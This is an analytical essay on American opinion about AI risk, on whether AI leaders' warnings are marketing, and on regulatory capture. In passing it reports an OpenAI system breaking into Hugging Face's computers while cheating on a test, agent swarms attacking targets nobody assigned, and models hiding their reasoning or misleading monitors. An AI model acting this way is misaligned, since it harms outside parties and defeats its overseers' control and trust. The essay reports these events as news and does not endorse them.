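People don't trust the government much either, though it has no commercial interest in exaggerating the danger. In the Pew study, 67% had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI, a larger share than doubted that companies would develop it responsibly. More Democrats than Republicans were skeptical of the government.

That party difference is probably due in part to who was president. In a separate study, AP-NORC (2026), a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling organization, asked whether people trusted information from federal agencies at least moderately. Between 2024 and 2026, as a Republican president replaced a Democrat, that level of trust rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. The study was about government information in general, and many of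 the agencies' statistics were probably compiled in much the same way throughout. If trust works similarly for AI, a change of president could make an official warning more credible to one party's supporters and less credible to the other's, even if the wording stayed the same.

Polls on which party people trust to handle AI seem to contradict each other. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans were narrowly ahead. Navigator found Democrats ahead by nine points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, taken on 24–28 September, in which the two parties were almost level and a larger group trusted neither.

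| Poll, as reported by | Trust Republicans more | Trust Democrats more | Neither (or unsure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rothschild (September 2026) | 42% | 40% | not reported |
| Labow (September 2026) | 21% | 23% | 39% (neither) |
| Navigator Research (October 2026) | 23% | 32% | 44% (neither or unsure) |

The Republican figure is twice as high in the first row as in the second. The Times polled voters and AP-NORC polled all adults, but that can't plausibly explain so large a difference. More likely, many people trust neither party and will say so if they can, but will name the one they usually vote for if pressed. The 2-point Republican lead was within the poll's margin of error.

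Navigator found that 44% trust neither party on AI, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration. The difference may be because the parties haven't settled on positions on AI. Rothschild says Democrats' views vary widely and Republicans don't all share Trump's wish to build as fast as possible. Voters who don't know what a party would do have little reason to trust it, so some of this lack of trust is probably uncertainty rather than suspicion.

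Majorities in two polls disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. The AP-NORC poll found 31% approving and 67% disapproving. Navigator, whose question left more people undecided, polled a few weeks after he told AI companies to "self-regulate" and found 33% approving and 52% disapproving. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to the Associated Press that the government was letting the companies do whatever they wanted.

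### What people say without a prompt

Public First gave its respondents the marketing explanation as an option. That made it easier to choose, and some of the 26% who chose it may never have thought of it before. Asking an open question and sorting the answers would better show whether people already had this suspicion.

In June 2023, days after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, the research group Rethink Priorities asked American adults what they thought of the statement and why. Among those who disagreed with it, the most common objections were that other problems deserved priority and that AI wouldn't cause extinction. Neither objection is about the speakers. Someone who thinks climate change is more urgent can reject the statement and still believe that everyone who signed it was honest.

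So in 2023 most objectors didn't think first of hype or hidden motives, even though the heads of three leading AI companies had signed. That may have changed, because three more years of news about AI companies' valuations have made a commercial motive much easier to think of.

For the more recent *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 adults open questions between 23 March and 3 April 2026, then transcribed and sorted their spoken answers. People described using AI and seeing its potential, but concern was widespread. The firm also asked which AI companies and tools people trusted and why, so complaints about companies in those answers weren't fully spontaneous. The replies to the opening question, which asked only how people felt about AI, are better evidence of how common the manipulation charge is.

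### Does distrust lead people to dismiss the danger or to want rules?

Distrust of AI companies could lead someone to dismiss the talk of danger as hype and see nothing to regulate, or to decide that the companies shouldn't be left to police themselves. The polls suggest that most distrustful Americans want rules. Safety campaigners often worry about cynical people who dismiss the warnings, while critics of the warnings often worry about people who believe them too easily.

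In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, so at least 60% of respondents must have both distrusted the leaders and supported the standards. That is at least four in five of those who distrusted the leaders. By the same arithmetic, at least 47% of all respondents both distrusted the leaders and were concerned about human survival, which is more than six in ten of those who distrusted them. These minimums are much firmer than the earlier one because they don't combine results from different polls.

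These results don't show that distrust makes people want rules, because the minority who trust the leaders might support the standards just as strongly. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), by Justin Bullock, Janet Pauketat and colleagues, comes closer to testing that link. It uses a nationally representative American survey from 2023 to examine how trust and perceived risk relate to support for measures ranging from slowing AI development to banning some advanced systems. People who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions, while those who trusted the government more or saw greater risks were more inclined to support them.

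The study measured attitudes at one time, so it can't establish what causes what. Enjoying AI may lead a person to trust the companies, see little risk and oppose restrictions, in which case trust doesn't cause the other two attitudes. But if distrust of companies mostly led people to dismiss the danger, distrustful people would probably support restrictions less, and Bullock and colleagues found that they supported them more.

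People who call the warnings marketing may still want rules. In Public First's poll, 26% of adults called the warnings marketing, and in Quinnipiac's, 14% didn't support the standards. If we combine the two polls and assume that the 14% all fall within the 26%, that leaves 12% of adults who think the warnings are marketing but support independent standards. A person may think that talk of extinction sells chatbots and also want someone to check whether the chatbots are safe for her children.

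The 86% needs careful reading, however, because "safety standards" are hard to oppose and the poll named no regulator, cost or penalty. The words "even if it slows down AI development" are meant to present a drawback, but 64% of adults in the AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too quickly, and for them a slowdown is a benefit. When the Politico poll set a pause against the benefits of more advanced AI, support was much lower, with 48% choosing the pause and 31% choosing to continue.

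The Politico question also had no middle option, and many of the 48% who chose a pause would probably have picked something milder if they could. When Quinnipiac offered four choices about pace, 47% of respondents wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want development slowed but not stopped.

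Campaigners' polls should be read even more carefully. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, lists a 2024 poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in which 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful, controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible. The question described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, which probably increased support for it.

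The same list includes a 2025 Gallup result that is more useful, because it is close to what Quinnipiac found in a different year. In the Gallup survey, 80% wanted rules for AI safety even if development slowed, and 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, a view shared by majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

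About two-thirds of Americans think the government should do more to regulate AI, and about two-thirds have little or no confidence in its ability to do so. They don't trust the companies to regulate themselves either, and many trust neither political party on AI. "Independent" standards may be popular partly because the word leaves unclear who would set them. Support would probably fall once a bill named an agency, especially among voters whose party didn't control it. Experiments are needed to measure how much the wording and the messenger change people's answers.

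### A danger that few people put first

In The Argument's poll, 27% of registered voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents both thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two issues.

If 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so but left AI out of their top two issues, then only about 2% thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two. That is about one in 14 of those who expect extinction. The other 4% who ranked AI that highly came from the 73% who didn't call extinction likely, or about one in 18 of them. Believing that AI will probably end the human race seems to make a voter hardly any more likely to treat it as a leading issue. Because the published numbers are rounded, the true share of believers who ranked AI in their top two could be anywhere from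 about 4% to 11%, but even 11% is low.

According to Jain's title, these voters don't care. That is possible, and perhaps some of them gave "likely" as an easy answer to a question they had never thought about. But a list of two issues leaves out most of what people care about. A voter who can't pay the rent may put the cost of living and health care first and still be frightened of AI. Others may see no way for politics to help. Theusch, the truck driver, said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". The Argument also asked its questions in early summer, before the September warnings.

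Those warnings may not have had a lasting effect on people's general view of AI. In Navigator's September survey, 42% of Americans viewed AI favorably and 51% unfavorably. By early October, 46% viewed it favorably and 45% unfavorably. Among Republicans, net favorability fell from 17 points in December 2025 to −1 in September, then rose to 15. A poll taken only in mid-September, when the warnings were at their loudest, would therefore have found Republicans unusually negative about AI. Other events in those weeks, including a White House summit with technology executives, may also have affected opinion, and a general opinion of AI isn't the same as a view of its risks. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reported for Pew in August that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and that concern among young adults was rising.

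## The charge that warnings are advertising

The 26% of Americans who called AI leaders' warnings marketing were choosing the short form of an argument that critics have made since at least 2019. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. When a company says its product is dangerous, people infer that the product is powerful.
2. Investors and customers want powerful products.
3. Founders know this.
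4. So founders give the warnings, or keep giving them, because the warnings sell.

Critics call such warnings fear-based marketing. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a communication professor at Boston College, jokes that an AI able to end civilization could surely deal with your email. More seriously, he argues that a technology that might kill everyone at least sounds worth the hundreds of billions of dollars investors have put into AI.

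People can reasonably infer that a model is powerful from its dangers when the harm and the benefit come from the same skill. A model that can break into a bank's computers can probably also find the bank's security holes before a thief does. Other dangers don't suggest power. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to hurt himself doesn't look any more capable, and no company boasts about that. If warnings were only advertising, founders would talk mostly about the dangers that make their models look powerful. They do talk about those dangers a great deal, but so would anyone who sincerely thought they were the largest.

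Even if warnings increase sales and founders know it, founders may give them for another reason. To show that sales are the reason, a critic would need evidence that founders would warn less if warnings no longer increased sales.

The phrase "or keep giving them" allows a weaker version of the charge that doesn't need this evidence. Suppose some founders fear AI and others don't, and investors prefer the fearful ones because their products sound more powerful. After a few years the fearful founders run the largest companies, and the public hears more alarm than it would have if investors had no preference. This could happen without anyone planning it or lying. Serazio seems to have something similar in mind when he calls the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

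### GPT-2 and "criti-hype"

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text for several mostly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the full model, saying that people could use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, and published a version less than a tenth the size. News outlets reported that the lab had built an AI too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

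Critics often treat the staged release of GPT-2 as the original case of fear-based marketing, and the timing fits. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. But OpenAI had no language model on sale until the following year, and it had presented the staged release as an experiment that might help labs handle more capable models later. The warning about GPT-2 was probably a false alarm, but cautious labs and publicity-seeking labs both give false alarms. Dario Amodei co-authored the GPT-2 paper, so critics had a precedent to cite when his own company, Anthropic, held back a model seven years later.

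Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes his definition of it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". His main targets were critics outside the companies, such as academics, journalists and documentary makers, who take a firm's claims about its technology at face value and then warn of terrible consequences. For example, someone who warns that social media companies can control their users' minds has accepted those companies' pitch to advertisers. The critic gets attention and the company gets free support for its claims, without anyone asking whether the product works.

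People can spread criti-hype without a hidden motive, so an unpaid campaigner can do it as easily as a founder. But a critic who repeats a company's claim after checking it isn't spreading hype, however frightening the claim is. Vinsel's argument is therefore best taken as a reason to check what the technology can do before arguing about people's motives for discussing it.

### Who makes the charge now

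In the Jacobin article, Richard Seymour applies Vinsel's word to people inside the companies. His examples are Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Seymour thinks such statements present the speakers' own work as supremely important and in need of enormous investment, though he doesn't doubt that both men mean what they say.

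Seymour grants that the warnings are sincere, so his case depends on their being wrong. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does, and that researchers call a regular pattern in its behavior a "goal" and then treat that goal as a cause. That may be a fair complaint about vocabulary, but the system can do the same harm whether or not "goal" is the right word. In July 2026 an OpenAI system broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, while trying to cheat on a test. According to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), OpenAI explained that the system went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal".

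Other critics put the commercial motive first. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue AI generate press and impress potential investors. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, the former technology executive Steve Dowling describes the founders' talk as part fundraising, part self-justification, part audience engagement and probably a little ego. Such a mix seems more plausible than a single secret motive.

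Rivals make the charge too. Sam Altman of OpenAI called Anthropic's messaging "fear-based marketing" in April 2026, although he had signed the 2023 statement on extinction himself. Elon Musk dismissed Coxon's warning as a "psy op" (psychological warfare) and a few days later endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown with the words "Dario is right", according to *阿莫迪的响指* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Both men have an interest in how Anthropic's warnings are received. If a founder's warning deserves skepticism because it helps him sell, his claim that a competitor's warning is a gimmick deserves skepticism for the same reason.

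AI companies would have trouble avoiding the suspicion whatever they did. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, point out that most people use AI as a somewhat better search engine, while the companies' employees work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them. The employees may be describing something real, but because their audience can't observe it, it sounds much the same as exaggeration.

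### Testing the charge on Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and claimed a large improvement in finding software weaknesses and writing exploits, which are programs or inputs that take advantage of those weaknesses. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited previously unknown weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic didn't put it on general sale. It gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software, along with up to $100 million in usage credits.

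Altman told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that this was "clearly incredible marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he compared it to announcing that you are about to drop a bomb on people and then offering them a shelter for $100 million. Anthropic was giving the credits away, not selling them, though free samples are also a sales technique. Soon afterwards, OpenAI released its own security tool and restricted access to it, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI’s got a brand problem. The CEOs aren’t helping*. OpenAI may have been copying the marketing, or it may have found that the restriction made sense.

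Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a better objection, that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model themselves. It was also unclear under what conditions the model had found the weaknesses, or how much people had helped. Restricting a model keeps it from criminals, but it also prevents skeptics from testing it, which would benefit a company whose model was disappointing.

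Some outsiders did get to test the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran in April. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company.

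The fullest outside assessment came in June from the research group Epoch AI. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them tests of writing exploits, into a single index. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Some skeptics had seen little difference between the two models, and Epoch AI found an innocent explanation, which was that some of the comparisons used an early internal version of Mythos. When the AI Security Institute tested the version that Anthropic had given its partners, it completed a second, harder simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier tests had produced no successes on that simulation.

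The evidence that Mythos was much better at finding weaknesses is less clear. In April, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record at 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Project Glasswing had also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if run with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Mozilla, however, considered it as good as elite human researchers.

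Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a large advance at exploits and that its abilities weren't just hype, but that its practical advantage in finding weaknesses was uncertain. Anthropic's claim about exploits therefore held up well, while its claim about finding weaknesses may have been exaggerated. Rob Wiblin, whose podcast had released an explainer video within days of the announcement, later wrote in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on the question. He had no model to sell, and if he overstated the danger, he did so in the way Vinsel described.

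None of this shows why Anthropic made the announcement, because a company with an impressive product can advertise it by telling the truth. The company's valuation doesn't show the motive either. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, before the Mythos announcement, and at $965 billion in May, after it. But by 凤凰网's figures, its annualized revenue rose from about $14 billion to about $47 billion over the same months, so the valuation fell from about 27 times revenue to about 21 times. If fear had inflated the price, one might expect that multiple to have risen. Still, the multiples of fast-growing companies often fall, and the announcement may have helped bring in some of the revenue.

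### Would anyone advertise this way?

A common reply to the charge is that the warnings are terrible advertising. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57% of respondents said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and 26% of voters viewed AI positively. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that 52% of Americans told the Pew Research Center in June that they were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021.

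These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Pew had already recorded 52% in the summer of 2023. Nearly all the increase came in the months after ChatGPT appeared, when the first extinction warnings were also widely reported, so the two causes are hard to separate. Over the next three years the warnings became louder, but the figure hardly changed. People also had many other reasons for concern, and 71% of Pew's respondents in 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

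An advertisement can repel the public and still work on investors. Axios argues that when founders describe AI as immensely powerful, they suggest that only a few companies can build it safely, which is "an effective message for fundraising but a scary pitch to consumers". Large corporate customers may also respond well. But according to Fortune (2026), one reason Anthropic has succeeded with them is that much of its safety work also made its models more reliable and easier to control. A company that buys software for its reliability is responding to a claim of safety, and it might well have bought the same software from a vendor that gave no warnings about extinction.

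Some investors think the warnings are bad for business. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained on a podcast that Amodei was turning the public against AI and thereby feeding opposition to data centers. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes the exchange, in which David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, also accused Amodei of using fear to obtain favorable rules. Local resistance and other obstacles blocked or delayed 48 data center projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. If Baker is right, warnings cost the industry money even when they help one company raise funds.

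Amodei answered that neither he nor any other AI leader was the main cause of the public's dislike. Willison (2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei calls the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He wrote that ordinary people have distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry for decades, and always think that somebody is "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He thought "actually curing cancer" would work, but cheerful advertising wouldn't, because most people find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive. He accepted that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered on their large promises.

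This explanation is convenient for him, but it fits the polls, in which Americans distrust most of the institutions involved. It also takes away one of his defenders' best arguments, that AI's unpopularity shows the warnings hurt the founders who gave them. If the warnings didn't make AI unpopular, its unpopularity can't show this. Defenders can argue that the warnings drove customers away or did little harm, but not both.

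Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, adds that Amodei and Altman both softened their predictions about job losses as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. This suggests that executives do adjust what they say to suit investors. But it also weakens the simplest form of the charge, that frightening predictions are meant to attract investors, because executives would then have little reason to soften them before a share sale.

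### The airline comparison

The airline industry decided long ago that talking about safety frightens customers. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airline advertisements avoided mountains, night flying, large bodies of water and maintenance work because they might make readers think of a crash. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s, when it advertised its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie and killed 270 people. One aviation security expert says this convinced the whole industry to stop using the word "safe".

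Gioino thinks Anthropic is repeating the mistake. Its television advertisement "There's hope in hard questions" showed a burning house, a crowd being scanned by facial recognition and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether AI could be trusted. Altman said he had thought it was satire. Gioino thinks engineers, safety researchers, investors and corporate buyers see such messages as a sign of diligence, but everyone else learns to associate AI with disaster.

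The comparison is good evidence that danger is a poor way to win over the general public. It's weaker as a defense of the founders' motives, because planes and AI differ in two ways. First, a dangerous ability such as hacking computers makes a model more capable, while a risk of crashing doesn't make a plane better. Second, a nervous passenger can avoid the danger by not flying, but declining to buy an AI model doesn't protect a company from a catastrophe that would kill everybody. Its managers may fear AI and still buy it, especially if their competitors have.

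### People with nothing to sell

Many people who don't run AI companies give the same warnings. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and began warning about the technology he had helped create. Fortune reported that Yoshua Bengio called for urgent international cooperation over Mythos. In September 2026 another former Anthropic employee, Joe Benton, wrote that he had left a safety team there "to hold AI companies accountable" and that humanity might not survive the arrival of superintelligence. More than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government about the risks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

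Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, has little reason to repeat their sales pitch. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he rejects the prediction of extinction by 2030 but thinks Coxon's account shows what people at OpenAI and Anthropic are really thinking. Coxon had spent about three years at the two companies, mostly at OpenAI, and was well placed to know. Marcus's view counters the claim that the idea of catastrophe is nothing but a sales device.

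But a disinterested scientist's warning is weak evidence of why a founder gives a similar one. A doctor with no shares in a drug company may agree that a disease is serious, and the company may still be exaggerating it to sell pills. Outside experts also aren't fully independent of the companies. Hinton and Bengio can judge the theory for themselves, but even experts often depend on what developers choose to disclose about the newest models.

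### Asking everyone to slow down

On 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei asked for limits on his own company, which a founder who only wanted to look powerful would have no obvious reason to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for the change. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

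His plan had three parts. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees; companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress; and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving the evaluators access. He added that pacing didn't mean halting training.

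This is only partly a costly signal. Evaluators working inside a company can find embarrassing things, and a company that was bluffing would probably keep them out. But Amodei asked for all companies to slow down together, which he wrote would let them do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If so, the slowdown wouldn't cost Anthropic much and might even help it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. 凤凰网 adds that its growth was already flattening, with annualized revenue up by about $17 billion in May, $13 billion in June and only $5 billion in July. The site's commentator writes that when the leaders of a race ask for a speed limit, either there is a cliff ahead or they want to keep their lead for good, and both may be true.

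Karpf's sharpest point, from his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), is that Amodei was very concerned but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq that autumn. Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI wouldn't list that year because the dispute over safety made it a bad time. He may have had other reasons, but if he meant it, he didn't think talk of catastrophe was helping to sell shares.

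Actual delays are better evidence of sincerity than proposals. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and, in August, was still holding back some of its largest training runs. Anthropic has said it delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. But outsiders don't know how much either delay hurt the company.

### What employees say in private

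Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November report on the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers described models that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them.

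People have little reason to advertise to their own colleagues, so private fear is better evidence of sincerity than a public essay. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that those executives would choose profits over safety. A publicist would hardly have included these criticisms, though a suspicious reader could object that the employees were talking to a reporter, that many of them probably own shares, and that "our secret models are far more powerful" is good publicity.

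The report makes it hard to believe that the companies invented the fear for the public, because so many people who work with the models share it. It is a much weaker defense of the executives, who are the main targets of the advertising charge.

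## The charge that safety rules protect large companies

A warning about AI can also help a company if it leads to laws that smaller competitors can't afford to obey. Some critics claim that fear of AI produces such laws, and that the largest firms want them because they hurt other firms more. This charge doesn't depend on the idea that fear sells chatbots.

### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

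Regulatory capture means bending rules, as they are written or enforced, to serve the regulated industry or its largest firms. Scholars usually credit the idea to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule" industries acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

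Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, control over who can enter the market, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. Control over entry can be worth more than cash, because newcomers would claim a share of the cash. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board hadn't allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Railroads got help against trucks in the early 1930s, when Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one, although the number of stations a truck serves doesn't change the damage it does to the road.

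*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, explains why businesses and moral campaigners can support the same regulation. When Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, he expected businesses to welcome his attacks on the costly ones, but some were afraid he would succeed. He explained their reaction using laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support them because thirsty customers then have to buy from bootleggers.

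The Baptists in this story are sincere, and the bootleggers' profits have no bearing on whether Sunday drinking does harm. The story also fits AI imperfectly, because bootleggers ignore the law they support, while an AI company that backs a safety law usually has to obey it. The company gains only if the law costs its competitors more, or if it was already doing what the law requires.

### What would show capture

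The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss think people diagnose capture far too easily. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as a process that consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Someone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

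1. Set out an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could defeat.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry meant this to happen, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

Showing that a company had a motive to influence a rule, or that it benefits from the rule, isn't enough to prove regulatory capture. Almost any rule benefits somebody. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would come to share the railroads' views and would satisfy the public while supervising the railroads only in name. Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as proof of capture, but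 it shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected capture to happen.

The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a workplace cotton dust standard once they had paid to comply with it, presumably because the expense now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the standard may have survived through inertia, or because the public liked it. An AI company that has already built a safety department may likewise want to keep a law that requires others to build one, but its support for the law doesn't show its motive.

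Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one, and weak when the industry has made a rule worse but the rule still does some good. They also describe "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or removed. An industry that persuades Congress to override strict state laws could be capturing policy just as much as one that asks for licenses. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* says that people on the left tend to see capture in weak laws and lax enforcement.

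The requirement to show intent is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may cause them to miss real cases. It also excludes cases where a founder sincerely supports a bad rule, which matters for AI. If she overrates the danger and persuades a legislature to require licenses, startups suffer as much as if she had planned it, but that would be a policy mistake rather than capture. The first of the three tests may be even harder to apply to AI, because nobody can say whether a license that closes a hundred startups serves the public interest without some view of how dangerous the models are.

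### Who pays for a fixed cost

Suppose a law costs every AI developer $2 million a year in lawyers, audits and paperwork. A firm with $10 million in revenue must spend 20% of it on compliance. If it had made a yearly profit of $1.5 million, it now loses $500,000 and may have to close. A firm with $10 billion in revenue spends only 0.02%.

The large firm might even gain. If ten such small firms closed and all their customers moved to it, its revenue would rise by $100 million a year. At a 15% profit margin, that would add $15 million in profit, compared with a $2 million expense.

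Regulation has favored large companies in other industries. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarizes examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which established firms can afford far more easily than small innovators. The banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit the industry. Peltzman accepts that such rules may still do more good than harm, so a rule can protect both patients and large drug companies.

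Legislators can exempt small firms by setting a size threshold. The table shows compliance costs as a share of revenue for a light rule costing $2 million a year, a heavy rule costing $50 million a year, and the same heavy rule limited to firms with more than $500 million in revenue.

| Annual revenue | Light rule | Heavy rule | Heavy rule with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 500% | 0% |
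| $600 million | 0.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The threshold exempts the smallest firm but not the middle one, which may be the giant's most serious challenger. It also discourages growth. A firm just below the line with a 15% margin would need about $333 million in extra revenue to recover the $50 million, so it might prefer to stay small or sell itself to a giant. Under the light rule, it would need only about $13 million. A threshold is therefore a better answer to the charge when the rule is cheap to follow.

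Legislators often favor small firms. In Stigler's data on oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%. He thought small firms had more influence in politics than in the market.

### Who makes the charge

The charge became common after May 2023, when Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI models. That October, the computer scientist Andrew Ng said in an interview that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture.

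Ng and LeCun were both defending open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) so that anyone can run and modify them. A developer can't recall a published model or watch how people use it. A law that holds developers responsible for later misuse could therefore stop a company like Meta from publishing its models. Startups that build on those free models would lose them even if the law exempted the startups themselves, so none of the size thresholds in the table would prevent the loss. Both men also had interests at stake, since Ng invests in AI startups and LeCun's employer was giving away models to weaken competitors that sold theirs.

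On the technology right, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in a 2023 essay. His Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and his bootleggers were chief executives who would profit from a government-protected cartel. Andreessen's firm invests in startups and campaigned in 2024 against California's first major AI safety bill.

Left-wing critics of monopoly reach a similar conclusion from opposite politics. They generally want the government to restrain AI companies but don't trust the companies to write the rules or to cooperate in private. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposes its own structure for safety talks. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, also says the largest companies want "cartel-like policy" (Information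 Age, *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says*, 2026).

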